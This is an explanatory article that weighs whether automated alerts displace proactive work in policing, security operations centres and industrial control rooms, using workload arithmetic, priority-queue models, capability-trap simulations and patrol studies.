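# Whether automated alerts crowd out proactive work by the people who respond to them

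## What alerts and proactive work are

An alert is a message from an automated system that something may need human attention. Gunshot sensors send alerts to police departments, intrusion detectors send them to the teams that guard computer networks, and instruments in refineries and power grids send them to control rooms. Issuing an alert takes a machine almost no effort, but answering one takes a person's time. The people who answer alerts usually also do proactive work, which means preventing trouble and looking for problems that no machine has flagged. Decades ago, police researchers asked whether telephone calls crowded out that work. The same question now arises wherever people respond to automated alerts.

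### Three shifts

A patrol officer starts a shift by signing in to the computer-aided dispatch system, the software dispatchers use to assign work and record who is doing what. During the shift, the dispatcher passes on calls from the public and automated alerts, such as a burglar alarm at a closed shop or a report from microphones that have detected a bang and estimated where it came from. The officer drives there, looks around, reports the result and becomes available again. Officers also do proactive work, which nobody dispatches, such as walking through a car park with repeated thefts at the right hour or stopping to talk to a shopkeeper who may have useful information. These tasks can go undone for months without triggering an alert.

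The second shift takes place in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked as entry-level analysts at a large university's centre during fourteen months of fieldwork. A typical alert there concerns a machine on campus that has exchanged traffic with a suspicious address. The analyst checks the suspicious address against reputation services, searches the logs for the machine, finds out which device held the campus address at the time, and looks up the device's owner in another system. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether an intrusion is real.

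The unprompted work in such a centre is threat hunting, which means searching systems for intruders that have not triggered an alert. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) assign hunting to the most senior of three tiers of analyst and the first sorting of alerts to the most junior. Hunters may still have to handle alerts, however. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) sketches an analyst's day in which the third-tier analyst sifts the same feed of alerts as the first tier and also takes on the cases that the first tier escalates.

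In a process plant, an alarm sounds when a reading passes its limit, such as the level in a tank, and the operator has to respond. Between alarms, operators mostly watch the readings. Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* describes panel operators who followed many process trends at once and learned to recognise when a value was going wrong. In the grid control room studied in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, operators on a quiet afternoon monitored the network, carried out planned maintenance operations and tried to anticipate trouble. The *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, includes a comparison in which operators spotted abnormal situations before any alarm 10% of the time with traditional displays and 48% with advanced ones.

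### The two kinds of work and the time they share

Reactive work is a response to an alert, a call or a request. People start proactive work without one of these prompts, to prevent trouble or to find problems that no alert has shown. Directed patrol, threat hunting and preventive maintenance are proactive even when a manager has scheduled them, because no event triggered them.

Usage varies between fields. The National Academies report on proactive policing uses the term for a department's strategy and expressly excludes the actions of individual officers, so an officer's own decision to check a doorway doesn't count. Plant engineers distinguish alerts from alarms, though both are alerts in the broad sense. ISA, the automation society whose standard governs alarms in process plants, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a response from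 the operator. Under the same standard, exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains, an alert is a notice of an abnormal condition that calls for assessment or action but does not meet the definition of an alarm.

Uncommitted time is paid time that alerts, calls and fixed duties do not take up. The Texas Police Chiefs Association uses this idea to calculate how many officers a department needs. It subtracts the time officers spend off work or in training, then the time they spend serving calls, and treats the remainder as available for traffic stops and crime reduction. Proactive work has to fit within that remainder but may not fill it. When some of the remainder is unused, extra alerts can take up the unused time first, without reducing proactive work.

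The total time left over after alerts can also mislead, because it may come in short pieces. *Understanding Is Key* reports that quiet time for railway signallers averaged 22% of the period observed, with a range from 4% to 66%. Individual quiet spells at the workstation lasted about 20 seconds on average, which is long enough to glance at the next screen but not to carry out an investigation that needs an unbroken hour. Some organisations therefore set aside protected time, meaning hours for proactive work that alerts may not interrupt.

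The alert load is the number of alerts multiplied by the staff time each one takes. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigations, reports that a large operation still had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after filtering, and that an analyst needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity one. At 200 a day, that comes to between 33 and 67 hours of work, or four to eight full shifts, not counting any time spent on threat hunting.

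Alerts differ in severity, and an average hides a good deal. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, build a cost model for AI assistants in security centres that adds up the time severity by severity. Simplified, it reads:

L = N × (p₁h₁t₁ + p₂h₂t₂ + …)

Here L is the load, N the number of alerts, p the share of alerts at a given severity, h the share of those that need a person, and t the staff time for each. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 900 are minor. If one minor alert in ten needs a person for five minutes, and every serious alert needs one for fifteen, the minor alerts take 7.5 hours and the serious ones 25. A filter that hid every minor alert would leave more than three-quarters of the load. The sum covers only work triggered by an event, so it leaves out threat hunting. A manager can use the model to estimate the hours saved, but not to find out whether analysts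 spent them hunting.

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. It is often tiny even with a good detector, because real attacks are rare. If 100 of a million events are attacks, a detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest raises about 10,100 alerts, of which about 1% are real. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation where roughly 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

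Low precision does not always mean a heavy load. An analyst who recognises a familiar harmless pattern can close the ticket quickly, but an officer must drive to the shop to learn that a burglar alarm was false. Precision is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because somebody has to decide which alerts count as real. Banstola and colleagues compared an AI assistant's verdicts with those of analysts on 108 tickets. On seven, the assistant's draft verdict was malicious but the analyst closed the case as benign. The researchers found one clear machine error among the seven and judged that either verdict was reasonable for the other six.

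### Four ways an alert reaches a person

How an alert arrives determines how much choice the recipient has. A dispatched alert is one that somebody must answer, usually at once. It interrupts what they were doing, even if they don't think it is worth answering. Gunshot alerts and plant alarms commonly work this way.

Other alerts go into a queue, and the analyst handles them one at a time in order of arrival. These alerts don't interrupt the current task, but a serious one can sit behind forty trivial ones. Proactive work begins only when the queue is empty or someone decides to leave it.

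In a ranked queue, a machine orders the alerts by their estimated importance, and people choose from the list or work down it. Ranking alone saves no time, because a team that must still clear the whole list has the same load in a better order. It saves time only if the team also has a stopping rule, which sets when people may leave the remaining alerts unanswered.

A filter is a rule or model that closes or hides some alerts before a person sees them. This lowers h in the formula, the share of alerts that need a person, and so reduces the load. But nobody will see a real attack among the hidden alerts unless someone goes searching without a prompt. Ndichu and colleagues also separate filtering, which happens before alerts reach the analyst's queue, from ranking, which orders the alerts that remain. Real systems combine these arrangements. A centre may filter its alerts, rank the rest, and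 still telephone an analyst at night about the top one.

### Displacement and alert fatigue

Displacement, or crowding out, is a fall in one kind of work caused by time spent on another. Alerts can displace other requests or proactive work. An officer who is checking a false alarm cannot answer an emergency call across the district, so the caller waits longer. This delay shows up in response times, which a study of Chicago's gunshot sensors measured. The same officer also cannot walk through the car park, but response times do not capture this loss because no caller is waiting. A study can therefore find long delays to other requests and still have no information about proactive work, which may have shrunk even more or may never have been taking place.

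The plant regulators' literature also leans towards other requests. The staffing method of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), calls for skilled operators to supervise the process continuously. It groups nuisance alarms with phone calls and administration as distractions to minimise, on the grounds that a distracted operator might miss other alarms.

Alert fatigue concerns attention. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient safety primer from a US health agency, describes busy workers who become desensitised to warnings and then ignore them or respond badly. The term is popular, but hardly anyone has defined it precisely. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found only one with an operational definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.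 They recommend measuring a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also note that a high dismissal rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If physicians dismiss one type of alert far more often than others, they may be misjudging that type, or its design may be poor. Fatigue would be a more likely explanation if dismissal rates were equally high for all types.

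Alert fatigue can reduce the displacement of other work, because someone who has stopped taking alerts seriously spends less time on them and may have more time for other tasks, though they also miss warnings. Definitions that merge fatigue and displacement hide this. Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue emerges when any of three quantities passes a local limit: the rate of false positives, the share of alerts that no analyst has decided on, or the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The decline in accuracy is a sensible measure of fatigue, but the share of undecided alerts also depends on staffing. A centre with too few analysts would exceed that limit even if they all stayed fully alert.

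### How researchers measure time, and what they miss

Dispatch logs are the cheapest source of data on how officers spend their time. They record the time of each change in an officer's status and separate community-initiated events from officer-initiated ones, though Police Chief Magazine's *The Next Frontier* warns that the records are often incomplete. Their main weakness is the status "available", which covers purposeful patrol, driving around, writing a late report and eating lunch.

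Security centres have ticket records instead. Casoria and colleagues take their time metrics from a widely used framework that measures the time from an alert's detection to the start of triage, and from there to the end of the analysis. These metrics measure elapsed time, so a ticket that stays open while a search runs, or while the analyst deals with two others, adds its whole length to the average. Casoria and colleagues also note that no single standard governs which metrics a centre should adopt.

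Observers can record work that logs miss. The researchers in the grid control room used eye tracking to record which screens an operator looked at, which is close to the only way to detect proactive watching, since it leaves no log entry. Observation is expensive, however, so samples stay small (their normal-operation recordings covered two afternoons), and people may behave differently with a researcher beside them. *Variation in officer downtime*, a review of eleven studies of police workload from 1970 to 2001, found that researchers used either dispatch records or observers.

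Diaries and self-reports can cover work that no system logs, but they depend on people remembering their time and guessing honestly. *Ask Me Anything* gives half of an analyst's time to sorting alerts and an eighth each to shift handover and report writing. In an eight-hour day, those shares are exactly four hours, one hour and one hour, which look more like estimates than measurements. Studies that combine timing with self-reports have the same problem. Banstola and colleagues timed analysts who closed tickets with the AI assistant, but had only the analysts' own estimates for the same work done by hand. From these, they put the saving at 30 to 50% for the heaviest users. If the analysts overestimated how long manual work took, the true saving is smaller.

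Opinion surveys are even weaker evidence on displacement. An analyst who agrees that alerts leave no time for hunting may be right, but the answer is a belief about how time is spent, not a measurement of it.

Nearly all of these methods capture proactive work least well. Dispatchers log responses, but self-started work is logged only if the officer reports it, so an officer can talk to a shopkeeper for twenty minutes while still listed as available. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* observes that many police record systems are not built to capture what officers do when they are not answering calls. Koper, Lum and colleagues (2020), in *Proactive policing in the United States*, surveyed 180 American agencies with at least 100 officers each. Most tracked only a few forms of proactive work, mainly traffic stops, property checks and some kind of patrol, and could not readily estimate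 how much uncommitted time their officers had.

This gap can bias a study in either direction. Busy officers may stop logging proactive work before they stop doing it, and the records will then show displacement that did not happen. Or a department may have logged so little proactive work that a real decline would not show up in the records. A department can narrow the gap by entering directed patrols in the dispatch system as if they were calls, so that they get the same time stamps as calls.

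### Three views

The displacement view holds that answering alerts uses up a fixed supply of paid time, and that proactive work is cut first because nobody is waiting for it. Sviridoff (1982), in *Calls for Service*, made much the same complaint about telephone calls, which by then determined most of what patrol forces did. People who emphasize supervision reply that patrol officers have often had spare time, and that how they use it depends on what managers direct, record and protect. Advocates of machine filtering and ranking accept that alerts can overwhelm people, but argue that software can now close or set aside enough of them to free hours for other work.

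## The view that alerts displace proactive work

The case for displacement starts with the limited number of staff hours in a shift. Suppose ten people work an eight-hour shift, giving them 80 staff hours, and 120 alerts arrive. If each alert takes 20 minutes and an average of 1.5 people, the alerts take 60 staff hours and leave 20 for everything else. If a new sensor raises the number of alerts by 25%, to 150, they take 75 hours, and the time left for other work falls by three-quarters, to 5 hours.

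### Proactive work gets what is left

The fall is steep because the remaining time is a small difference between two large numbers. If alerts take A hours out of H, a 1% rise in alerts cuts the remaining time by A/(H − A) per cent. For this team the ratio is 60/20, or 3, so a 25% rise in alerts cuts the remaining time by 75%. A team that spent 40 of its 80 hours on alerts would have a ratio of 1 and would lose a quarter of its remaining time from the same rise. At 72 hours the ratio is 9, and 10% more alerts would leave 48 minutes for the whole team.

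The team has less than 20 hours for proactive work, because meals, briefings and vehicle maintenance come out of the same time, as Price points out in *Staffing Police Agencies*. If these take an hour per person, the team has 10 hours for proactive work before the extra alerts, which need 15. But the alerts displace proactive work only if people were using those 10 hours for it.

Price, a retired police chief, draws on staffing reviews by the Texas Police Chiefs Association and consulting firms to describe what officers can do with different amounts of uncommitted time. When 40 to 50% of their day is uncommitted, they can work crime hot spots, keep watch on known offenders and design responses to particular problems. At 30%, they can answer calls, make arrests and write tickets, but cannot make any significant effort to reduce crime. As the figure nears 20%, traffic stops fall, training lapses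 and officers begin to go alone to calls that need two. On this scale, the ten-person team's uncommitted time drops from 25% to about 6%. These levels come from reviewers' experience, and Price does not report how many proactive hours officers worked at each one.

Price also describes how officers spend less time on a call when they expect another one soon. This weakens the arithmetic, which assumes that the time per alert stays constant. If the ten-person team cut its average from 20 minutes to 16, the 150 alerts would take the same total time as the original 120. Visits would be more hurried, but the team would have as much time for proactive work as before.

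### Alerts go first

On this view, proactive work loses time to alerts, rather than the reverse, because only alerts have someone waiting for them and so get priority. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for this, the two-class priority queue. Whoever becomes free takes the next alert if there is one, and starts a proactive task only when no alert is waiting. In the simplest version, people finish any task they have started, even if an alert comes in meanwhile.

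The model needs four quantities:

- W₀ is the average time still to run on the job in progress when a new task joins the list, counting zero if nobody is working.
- ρ₁ is the alert load as a fraction of the available staff time.
- ρ₂ is the same fraction for proactive work.
- W₂ is the average time a proactive task waits before someone starts it.

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the wait step by step for a single worker. An alert waits for the current job to end and for the alerts ahead of it. The alerts ahead amount, on average, to ρ₁ times the wait itself, so the alert's wait W₁ equals W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges to W₀ / (1 − ρ₁). A proactive task has to wait for more. Ahead of it are the current job, the alerts already waiting (ρ₁W₁), the earlier proactive tasks (ρ₂W₂), and every alert that arrives while it waits (ρ₁W₂). Adding these up and solving for W₂ gives:

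W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

As the alert load grows, both brackets shrink and the wait gets longer. The formula for alerts contains only the first bracket, so congestion delays them much less.

Suppose that proactive work would take 0.2 of the staff's time and that alerts and proactive tasks have the same average length. Suppose too that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many jobs are short and a few are very long. The formula in Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014) then gives W₀ as the total load multiplied by the average job length. With an alert load of 0.6, W₀ is 0.8 job lengths, and a proactive task waits 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.2), or 10 job lengths. Raising the alert load to 0.75 lengthens the wait to 0.95 / (0.25 × 0.05), or 76 job lengths.

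The single worker is an extreme case, because on a team someone is usually about to finish a job. Another set of Technion notes gives the equivalent formula for a team that shares one list. The table applies both formulas to jobs that average 20 minutes.

| Average wait | Alert load 0.60 | Alert load 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, alert | 40 minutes | 76 minutes |
| One worker, proactive task | 3 hours 20 minutes | 25 hours 20 minutes |
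| Team of ten, alert | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Team of ten, proactive task | 10 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |

In the team of ten, alerts wait less than five minutes longer than before, while proactive tasks wait about two hours longer. A manager who tracks only alert response times would see a small increase and might reasonably think the team was coping.

The formula describes delay, though, because people eventually do every proactive task as long as the two loads add up to less than 1. Delay becomes displacement when a task expires before anyone does it. A patrol planned for the hour when thieves visit a car park, for example, is worth little the next morning. Delay also becomes displacement once the total load reaches 1, because the list of tasks then grows without limit. The ten-person team passes this point after the increase in alerts. Its original 60 hours of alerts are a load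 of 0.75, so 16 hours of proactive work (0.2) just fit. After the increase, only 5 hours are free, and the backlog grows by 11 hours every shift until someone abandons it.

### Interruptions and broken time

People rarely get to finish what they are doing before responding to a dispatched alert. Queueing theorists call this preemption, and a low-priority job may be interrupted several times before anyone completes it, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Theorists usually assume that a worker resumes exactly where they stopped, with no loss of time or effort. People who hold the displacement view disagree, arguing that the free time between alerts comes in pieces too short to use and that each restart takes extra time or effort.

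The ten-person team illustrates the first problem. Each member answers 18 alerts a shift and has two hours free. Evenly spaced alerts would split those two hours into gaps of under seven minutes, leaving nobody a clear hour. Real alerts bunch together, which leaves some longer gaps. If they arrive at random and each person answers their own, each person gets a clear hour about once every two shifts. After the 25% rise, that drops to about once every twelve shifts. This is a fall of more than four-fifths, larger than the fall in total free time. A team could avoid much of this loss if members took turns off the alert list, a form of protected time.

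According to the psychological account summarised in *Souffleur* (2026), the memory of a suspended goal fades while attention is elsewhere, and people have to recall it, which is easier with a cue on the screen. *Counting the Wait* (2026), reviewing the same literature, lists slower work, more errors and higher workload among the effects of interruptions, and notes that they do less harm at natural breaks in a task. A dispatcher cannot usually wait for a natural break. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which an interruption of only five seconds made people take longer than normal over the next step of a seven-step computer task.

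In offices the breaks are much longer. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, shadowed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a financial services contractor for three days each and timed everything they did. Something interrupted 57% of their stretches of work. They resumed 77% of the interrupted work the same day, on average after 25 minutes and 26 seconds. They worked on more than two other things in between, on average, so most of that interval was work of some kind, not time spent recovering their concentration. Still, people reported losing their place. One said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing."

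Two findings of the office study complicate its use as evidence for this view. Participants interrupted themselves slightly more often than others interrupted them, so a team with no alerts would still face interruptions. They also found interruptions useful when these concerned their current task, so an alert about the machine a threat hunter is examining may speed up the hunt.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether interruptions slow work down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as a company's personnel manager. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message.

 

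Participants finished a batch of emails in a little over 20 minutes when the supervisor kept interrupting them and in nearly 23 minutes when nobody did, not counting the time spent on the interruptions themselves. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly less. They also rated their stress at about 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 without interruptions. The researchers suggest that people who expect to lose time work faster to compensate.

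In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, a George Mason University study, 54 students planned and wrote three essays. By contrast, interruptions here lowered the quality of the work, whether they came during the planning or the writing. The difference between the tasks probably matters. An email reply takes a minute or two and stands alone, while an essay requires the writer to keep an argument in mind. Tracing an intruder through weeks of logs is more like writing an essay, while checking doors on a street is more like answering emails. Interruptions may therefore damage investigative work more than routine patrol, but none of these experiments tested either.

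### When neglected prevention brings more alerts

In the argument so far, the extra alerts have outside causes, and the damage stops when the alerts do. The strongest version of the view adds a feedback loop, in which skipped prevention produces more alerts, which leave less time for prevention.

The model comes from research on manufacturing and product development. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew it from more than a dozen case studies of organisations trying to improve how they worked. Output depends on hours worked and on the organisation's capability, meaning how much each hour yields. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, and capability decays if people neglect it. When output falls short, managers press for more work. Staff first give up breaks and stay late, and when they have no more hours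 to give, they spend less time on improvement. Output rises for a while because capability decays slowly. As capability falls, the shortfall returns and managers press harder. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, and they trace one instance of it to deferred maintenance in chemical plants.

Managers can find the trap hard to see. In a hypothetical example from Repenning and Sterman, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. People find two by cutting breaks and web surfing, and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours, credits all of them to harder work, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. In the dispute over supervision, a chief who finds officers doing little proactive work may likewise blame poor discipline when the cause is overload. But a theory that can explain away the evidence for its rival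 is also harder to test.

Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, added a threshold. They simulated a firm that launches one product a year and divides its developers between finishing this year's product and planning the next. When there are too few developers, they work on the product nearest launch. The following year's product then reaches the design stage with poor plans and more defects, and needs still more developers to rescue it, which the paper calls firefighting. In the simulation, a firm that completes 60% of its planned early work one year completes about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. A firm that completes 40% manages only about 25% the next year and falls towards none after that. The tipping point lies somewhere between 40% and 60%.

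A temporary increase in workload can push a firm past the tipping point. In a simulation by Repenning and colleagues, a firm recovered from a 20% increase that lasted one year, but it never recovered from a 25% increase of the same length, even though its workload returned to normal. Firms that were busier to begin with could recover only from smaller increases, so the researchers recommend keeping some staff time unassigned. They also warn against giving an overloaded team new tools, because learning to use them adds to the workload.

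If alerts take the place of late defects and proactive work takes the place of early planning, the model describes a team that one bad month could trap permanently in responding to alerts. The 20% and 25% figures belong to the simulated firm and should not be applied to a police department, but the condition for the trap can be. In a simple version, the outcome depends on whether an hour of prevention saves more or less than an hour of later alert work. Suppose a one-off surge takes 10 of the ten-person team's 20 free hours. If each skipped hour of prevention creates half an hour of alert work in the next period, the extra alert work runs 10, 5, then 2.5 hours and dies away. If each skipped hour creates an hour and a half, it runs 10, 15, then 22.5 hours, and by the third period the team has no time for prevention.

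That number surely varies with the kind of alert. A neglected pump fails and sets off alarms, so preventive maintenance in a plant could save as many hours as it takes. Where nearly all alerts are false, even preventing every real event would hardly change the load. Adjusting the detector would change it, but a busy team can easily put that off because no single alert requires it. The feedback may therefore come more from neglected detector settings than from neglected patrols or hunts.

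Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, describe a faster kind of collapse, which does not involve prevention. Their model grew out of case studies such as the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, where a crew faced a run of small, familiar problems. In the model, unresolved interruptions pile up and cause stress. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain point it slows them down, and the pile grows. In the simulation, the team coped when the rate of interruptions doubled for one minute, but collapsed when it rose by 120% for the same minute. The hump-shaped link between stress and performance is an old and disputed idea in psychology, and Rudolph and Repenning defend it only for work under severe time pressure.

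The model leaves out the interrupted task, so it doesn't directly show how much proactive work still gets done. It does show how the time per alert could rise under pressure, whereas Price's hurried officers and the email experiment suggest that it falls. Both could happen in the same team, with people speeding up at first and then struggling and slowing down.

### What the view assumes, and what would refute it

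The argument depends on three conditions. First, the team must answer every alert. If it could ignore the weakest 30 of its 150 alerts, alert work would fall back to 60 hours. Second, staffing and working hours must be fixed. Two more people on the shift would add 16 hours, more than the 15 that the new alerts take, and overtime has the same effect until people tire or the budget runs out. Third, proactive work must have no protected time.

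Few workplaces meet all three conditions completely, so it is more useful to ask how much proactive work a team loses for each extra hour of alerts. In the opening example the team lost one hour, because 15 extra hours of alerts replaced 15 hours of proactive work. A team could instead absorb the extra alerts by using idle time, cutting breaks, working overtime or taking less care over each alert. If it does, it loses almost no proactive work and the view is wrong about that team, however long its queue of alerts.

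The clearest refutation would come from a team that met all three conditions and had little idle time, because the view should hold most strongly there. The view would be wrong about that team if its alert load rose substantially and its hours of proactive work, recorded by observers or reliable logs, stayed the same. Removing alerts would be nearly as good a test. If the view is right, when an organisation switches off a source of alerts and keeps its staff, proactive hours should rise by roughly the time saved. If they do not, something other than alerts was limiting them.

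The feedback loop needs a separate test, because proactive work could fall during a surge without causing more alerts later. A researcher would have to track the team's alert load for months after the surge and compare it with that of a similar team that had kept up its preventive work.

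## The view that supervision, not alert volume, limits proactive work

People who emphasise supervision argue that officers usually have more free time than they use, so extra alerts mostly fill that time and rarely determine how much proactive work officers do. They think what supervisors ask for, check and reward matters more. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much free time officers normally have.

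### How much free time patrol officers have

Most of the evidence concerns telephone calls, which take up officers' time in the same way as alerts. Famega's *Variation in officer downtime* defines downtime, for all eleven studies it reviews, as the share of a shift that officers did not spend responding to calls from the public. Downtime averaged 70% in the studies that used dispatch records and 79% in those that used observers. Famega concluded that patrol officers had always had a lot of time that managers could put to other uses. But downtime included meals, paperwork and trips to the garage, so not all of it was uncommitted.

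*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) breaks down how patrol officers in Kansas City, Missouri, spent their time, based on 1,230 hours of ride-along observation over ten weeks. Officers were available for calls about 60% of the time. The table converts the shares to minutes of an eight-hour shift.

| Activity | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|
| Calls and other commitments | 191 |
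| Looking for suspicious people, stolen cars and traffic offences while on the move | 68 |
| Police work while parked, such as reports and surveillance, and talking to colleagues about cases | 75 |
| Meals, rest, personal errands, driving around out of boredom and small talk | 74 |
| Travel to and from the station, court or garage | 72 |

The 74 minutes of non-police activity include meals, so they are less damning than they look. Still, the department kept nearly five hours of each shift free, largely for patrol, and officers spent little more than one of those hours patrolling.

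*Managing Police Patrol Time* (Famega, Frank and Mazerolle, 2005) examined who decides how officers use their time between dispatched calls. Observers accompanied Baltimore officers on 163 shifts, or 1,304 hours, in 1999. On average, officers spent over 75% of a shift on something other than dispatched calls. Supervisors, colleagues or members of the public directed only 6% of that unassigned time, or about 22 minutes in every six hours. Supervisors' instructions tended to be vague and didn't mention any proactive strategy. The paper recommended that departments analyse crime patterns, turn the results into specific instructions and check that officers carry them out.

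However, the 6% figure measures direction by managers, not proactive work, so an officer who chose to watch a car park for an hour would count as undirected. The Baltimore study is good evidence that managers rarely directed officers' free time, but weaker evidence that officers wasted it.

Newer figures come from England and Wales, where officers and staff in operational roles recorded their shifts for a week in February 2023. The Home Office's *Police Activity Survey (second edition)*, updated in April 2026, covers 6.1 million hours in 35 of the 43 police forces. Specific crimes took 34.9% of the time and specific safety or welfare incidents 12.0%, leaving 53.1% that was not tied to an incident. Visible patrol was the largest item in that remainder, at 6.7% of all police time, or about half an hour of an eight-hour shift. Proactive work as a whole, which also includes community involvement,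 crime prevention, intelligence gathering and operations that the police start themselves, took about 13% of police time.

The 53.1% includes training, custody duties, paperwork and management, and the respondents were not only patrol officers, so it would be a mistake to treat it as spare time. Respondents recorded just 0.1% of their time as waiting. The real figure could be higher, because people may be reluctant to report idleness to their employer, but the survey gives little evidence of a large amount of idle time. London's Metropolitan Police did not take part.

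### Busy hours and short gaps

Some shifts can have almost no free time even when the average shift has more. *911 and the Failure of Police Rapid Response* (Moskos, 2007) analyses a year of dispatched calls in Baltimore's Eastern District, a poor area with a lot of drug crime, where Moskos was a uniformed officer. The district's police handled 113,205 calls in 2000, or about one an hour for each patrol officer. The district was generally busy from noon to 2 a.m. and slow from 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. Moskos writes that officers in busy districts can do little except answer calls.

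One call an hour is compatible with either view, because the effect depends on how long calls take and how many officers attend. If each call takes 20 minutes, an officer has two-thirds of the hour free, close to the average that the Baltimore observers recorded. But Moskos's count leaves out calls that officers attend as backup. If each officer also spent 20 minutes an hour backing up a colleague, only a third of the hour would remain. On Price's scale, that is barely above the level at which officers can answer calls but make no significant effort to reduce crime. Free time before dawn does little to make up for this, because no shopkeepers are around to talk to.

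Automated alarms made up only 8.3% of the Eastern District's calls, or roughly one for each officer every twelve hours, so officers would have gained little time if the department had stopped answering them. The supervision view is therefore right that alert volume was not the main limit on proactive work in that district that year, although total call volume may have been.

Short gaps between calls also hinder some proactive work less than others. *Filaments of crime* (2019) cites research in which police visits of up to 15 minutes to places with concentrated crime significantly reduced calls for service, while longer visits brought diminishing returns. If calls reach an officer at random, once an hour on average, an officer who has just become free has a 78% chance of 15 minutes without a call and a 37% chance of an hour without one. At two calls an hour, the chances are 61% and 14%. A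 supervisor can therefore fit short patrol visits into quite a busy shift, but an investigation that needs an unbroken hour is much harder to fit in. This makes the supervision view more plausible for patrol than for threat hunting.

Another weakness is that the Baltimore data date from 1999, when dispatched calls took less than a quarter of a shift. *Re-evaluating Reactive Policing* (Verlaan, 2025), a doctoral thesis based mainly on Dutch police data, cites a 2020 study for the estimate that police departments spend around half their time on reactive work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because reactive work includes follow-up investigation as well as calls. But a chief who relied on the 1999 average today could easily overestimate how much spare time officers have.

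A smaller police force does not necessarily do less proactive work. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, found that as the number of sworn officers in Washington, D.C., shrank, the mix of arrests shifted substantially towards proactive enforcement between 2022 and 2025. Its researchers infer that headcount is not the main constraint on public safety. However, arrests are an imperfect guide to how officers spend their time. The police may have changed which offences they pursued without changing the hours they spent looking for them.

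### What officers do with undirected time

Departments can discourage proactive work without intending to. Moskos describes pressure on officers to be "in service", meaning available for the next call. Departments need some spare capacity to answer emergencies quickly. But an officer parked alone in an empty car park counts as in service, while one dealing with people, such as a shopkeeper, counts as out of service. A supervisor who watches that status will be happier with the first officer.

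Training can have a similar effect. In Kansas City, Kelling and colleagues found that recruits learned about patrol informally, from guest speakers and the officers who trained them. Nobody taught them how to judge whether a patrol activity was useful. They could choose where to drive within their area but had no alternative methods.

The Kansas City department also stopped preventive patrol in some areas. Officers assigned to those areas spent 29% of their free time on non-police activities, compared with 23% for officers elsewhere. They spent about the same share on mobile police work as the other groups. Relieving officers of a routine duty did not by itself lead them to do more useful work.

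Verlaan's trial in Amsterdam is a closer test, because it was meant to give officers time for proactive work. A local police team moved all of its proactive capacity into about a tenth of its territory. Verlaan estimates that this raised police presence there four- to fivefold, but had no location data or patrol logs to confirm it. The officers were supposed to choose the problems, plan the responses and organise themselves. They met partner organisations, visited the area with the researchers and had €3,000 to spend.

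About half the officers at the planning workshop doubted that analysing problems should be their job. Six weeks into the trial, many said they did not know what to do next, and they often patrolled without a plan. The project's leaders then appointed two officers to lead each of three themes: traffic safety, repeat offenders and relations with residents. This changed little, and one pair spent about four months planning a one-day event that never happened. The €3,000 remained unspent.

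The trial supports the claim that free time is not enough for proactive work. It provides less evidence on whether supervision would have solved the problem, because the leaders had designed the project around self-direction and were reluctant to give firmer orders. Verlaan measured calls for service and public opinion, not hours of proactive work, so the evidence on how officers used their time comes from interviews.

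### Whether the lost patrol prevents crime

Losing proactive work matters only if the work was worth doing. For a year from October 1972, the Kansas City police department varied patrol across 15 areas. Officers entered five areas only to answer calls, patrolled another five at two to three times the usual level, and patrolled the remaining five as normal. Kelling and colleagues found no effect on crime, fear of crime, public satisfaction or response times. Of their 648 statistical comparisons, 40 were significant, while chance alone would produce about 32 at the usual 5% threshold.

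The city's police chief, Joseph McNamara, concluded that officers could use their free time for something other than routine patrol without harming public safety. If so, alerts that displace routine patrol do little harm. His conclusion also strengthens the case for supervision, because it implies that managers should give officers something better to do.

However, the experiment was weaker than its reputation. Verlaan lists several critics' objections, including that it had too few beats to reliably detect even large differences in crime and that the researchers had not measured how much patrol each beat actually received. In *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the original crime data, comparing beats with extra patrol to beats with normal patrol. They excluded the beats without patrol because critics had questioned whether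 officers followed the rules there. The results suggested, though not conclusively, that extra patrol modestly reduced crime, by about half as much as hot-spot studies find.

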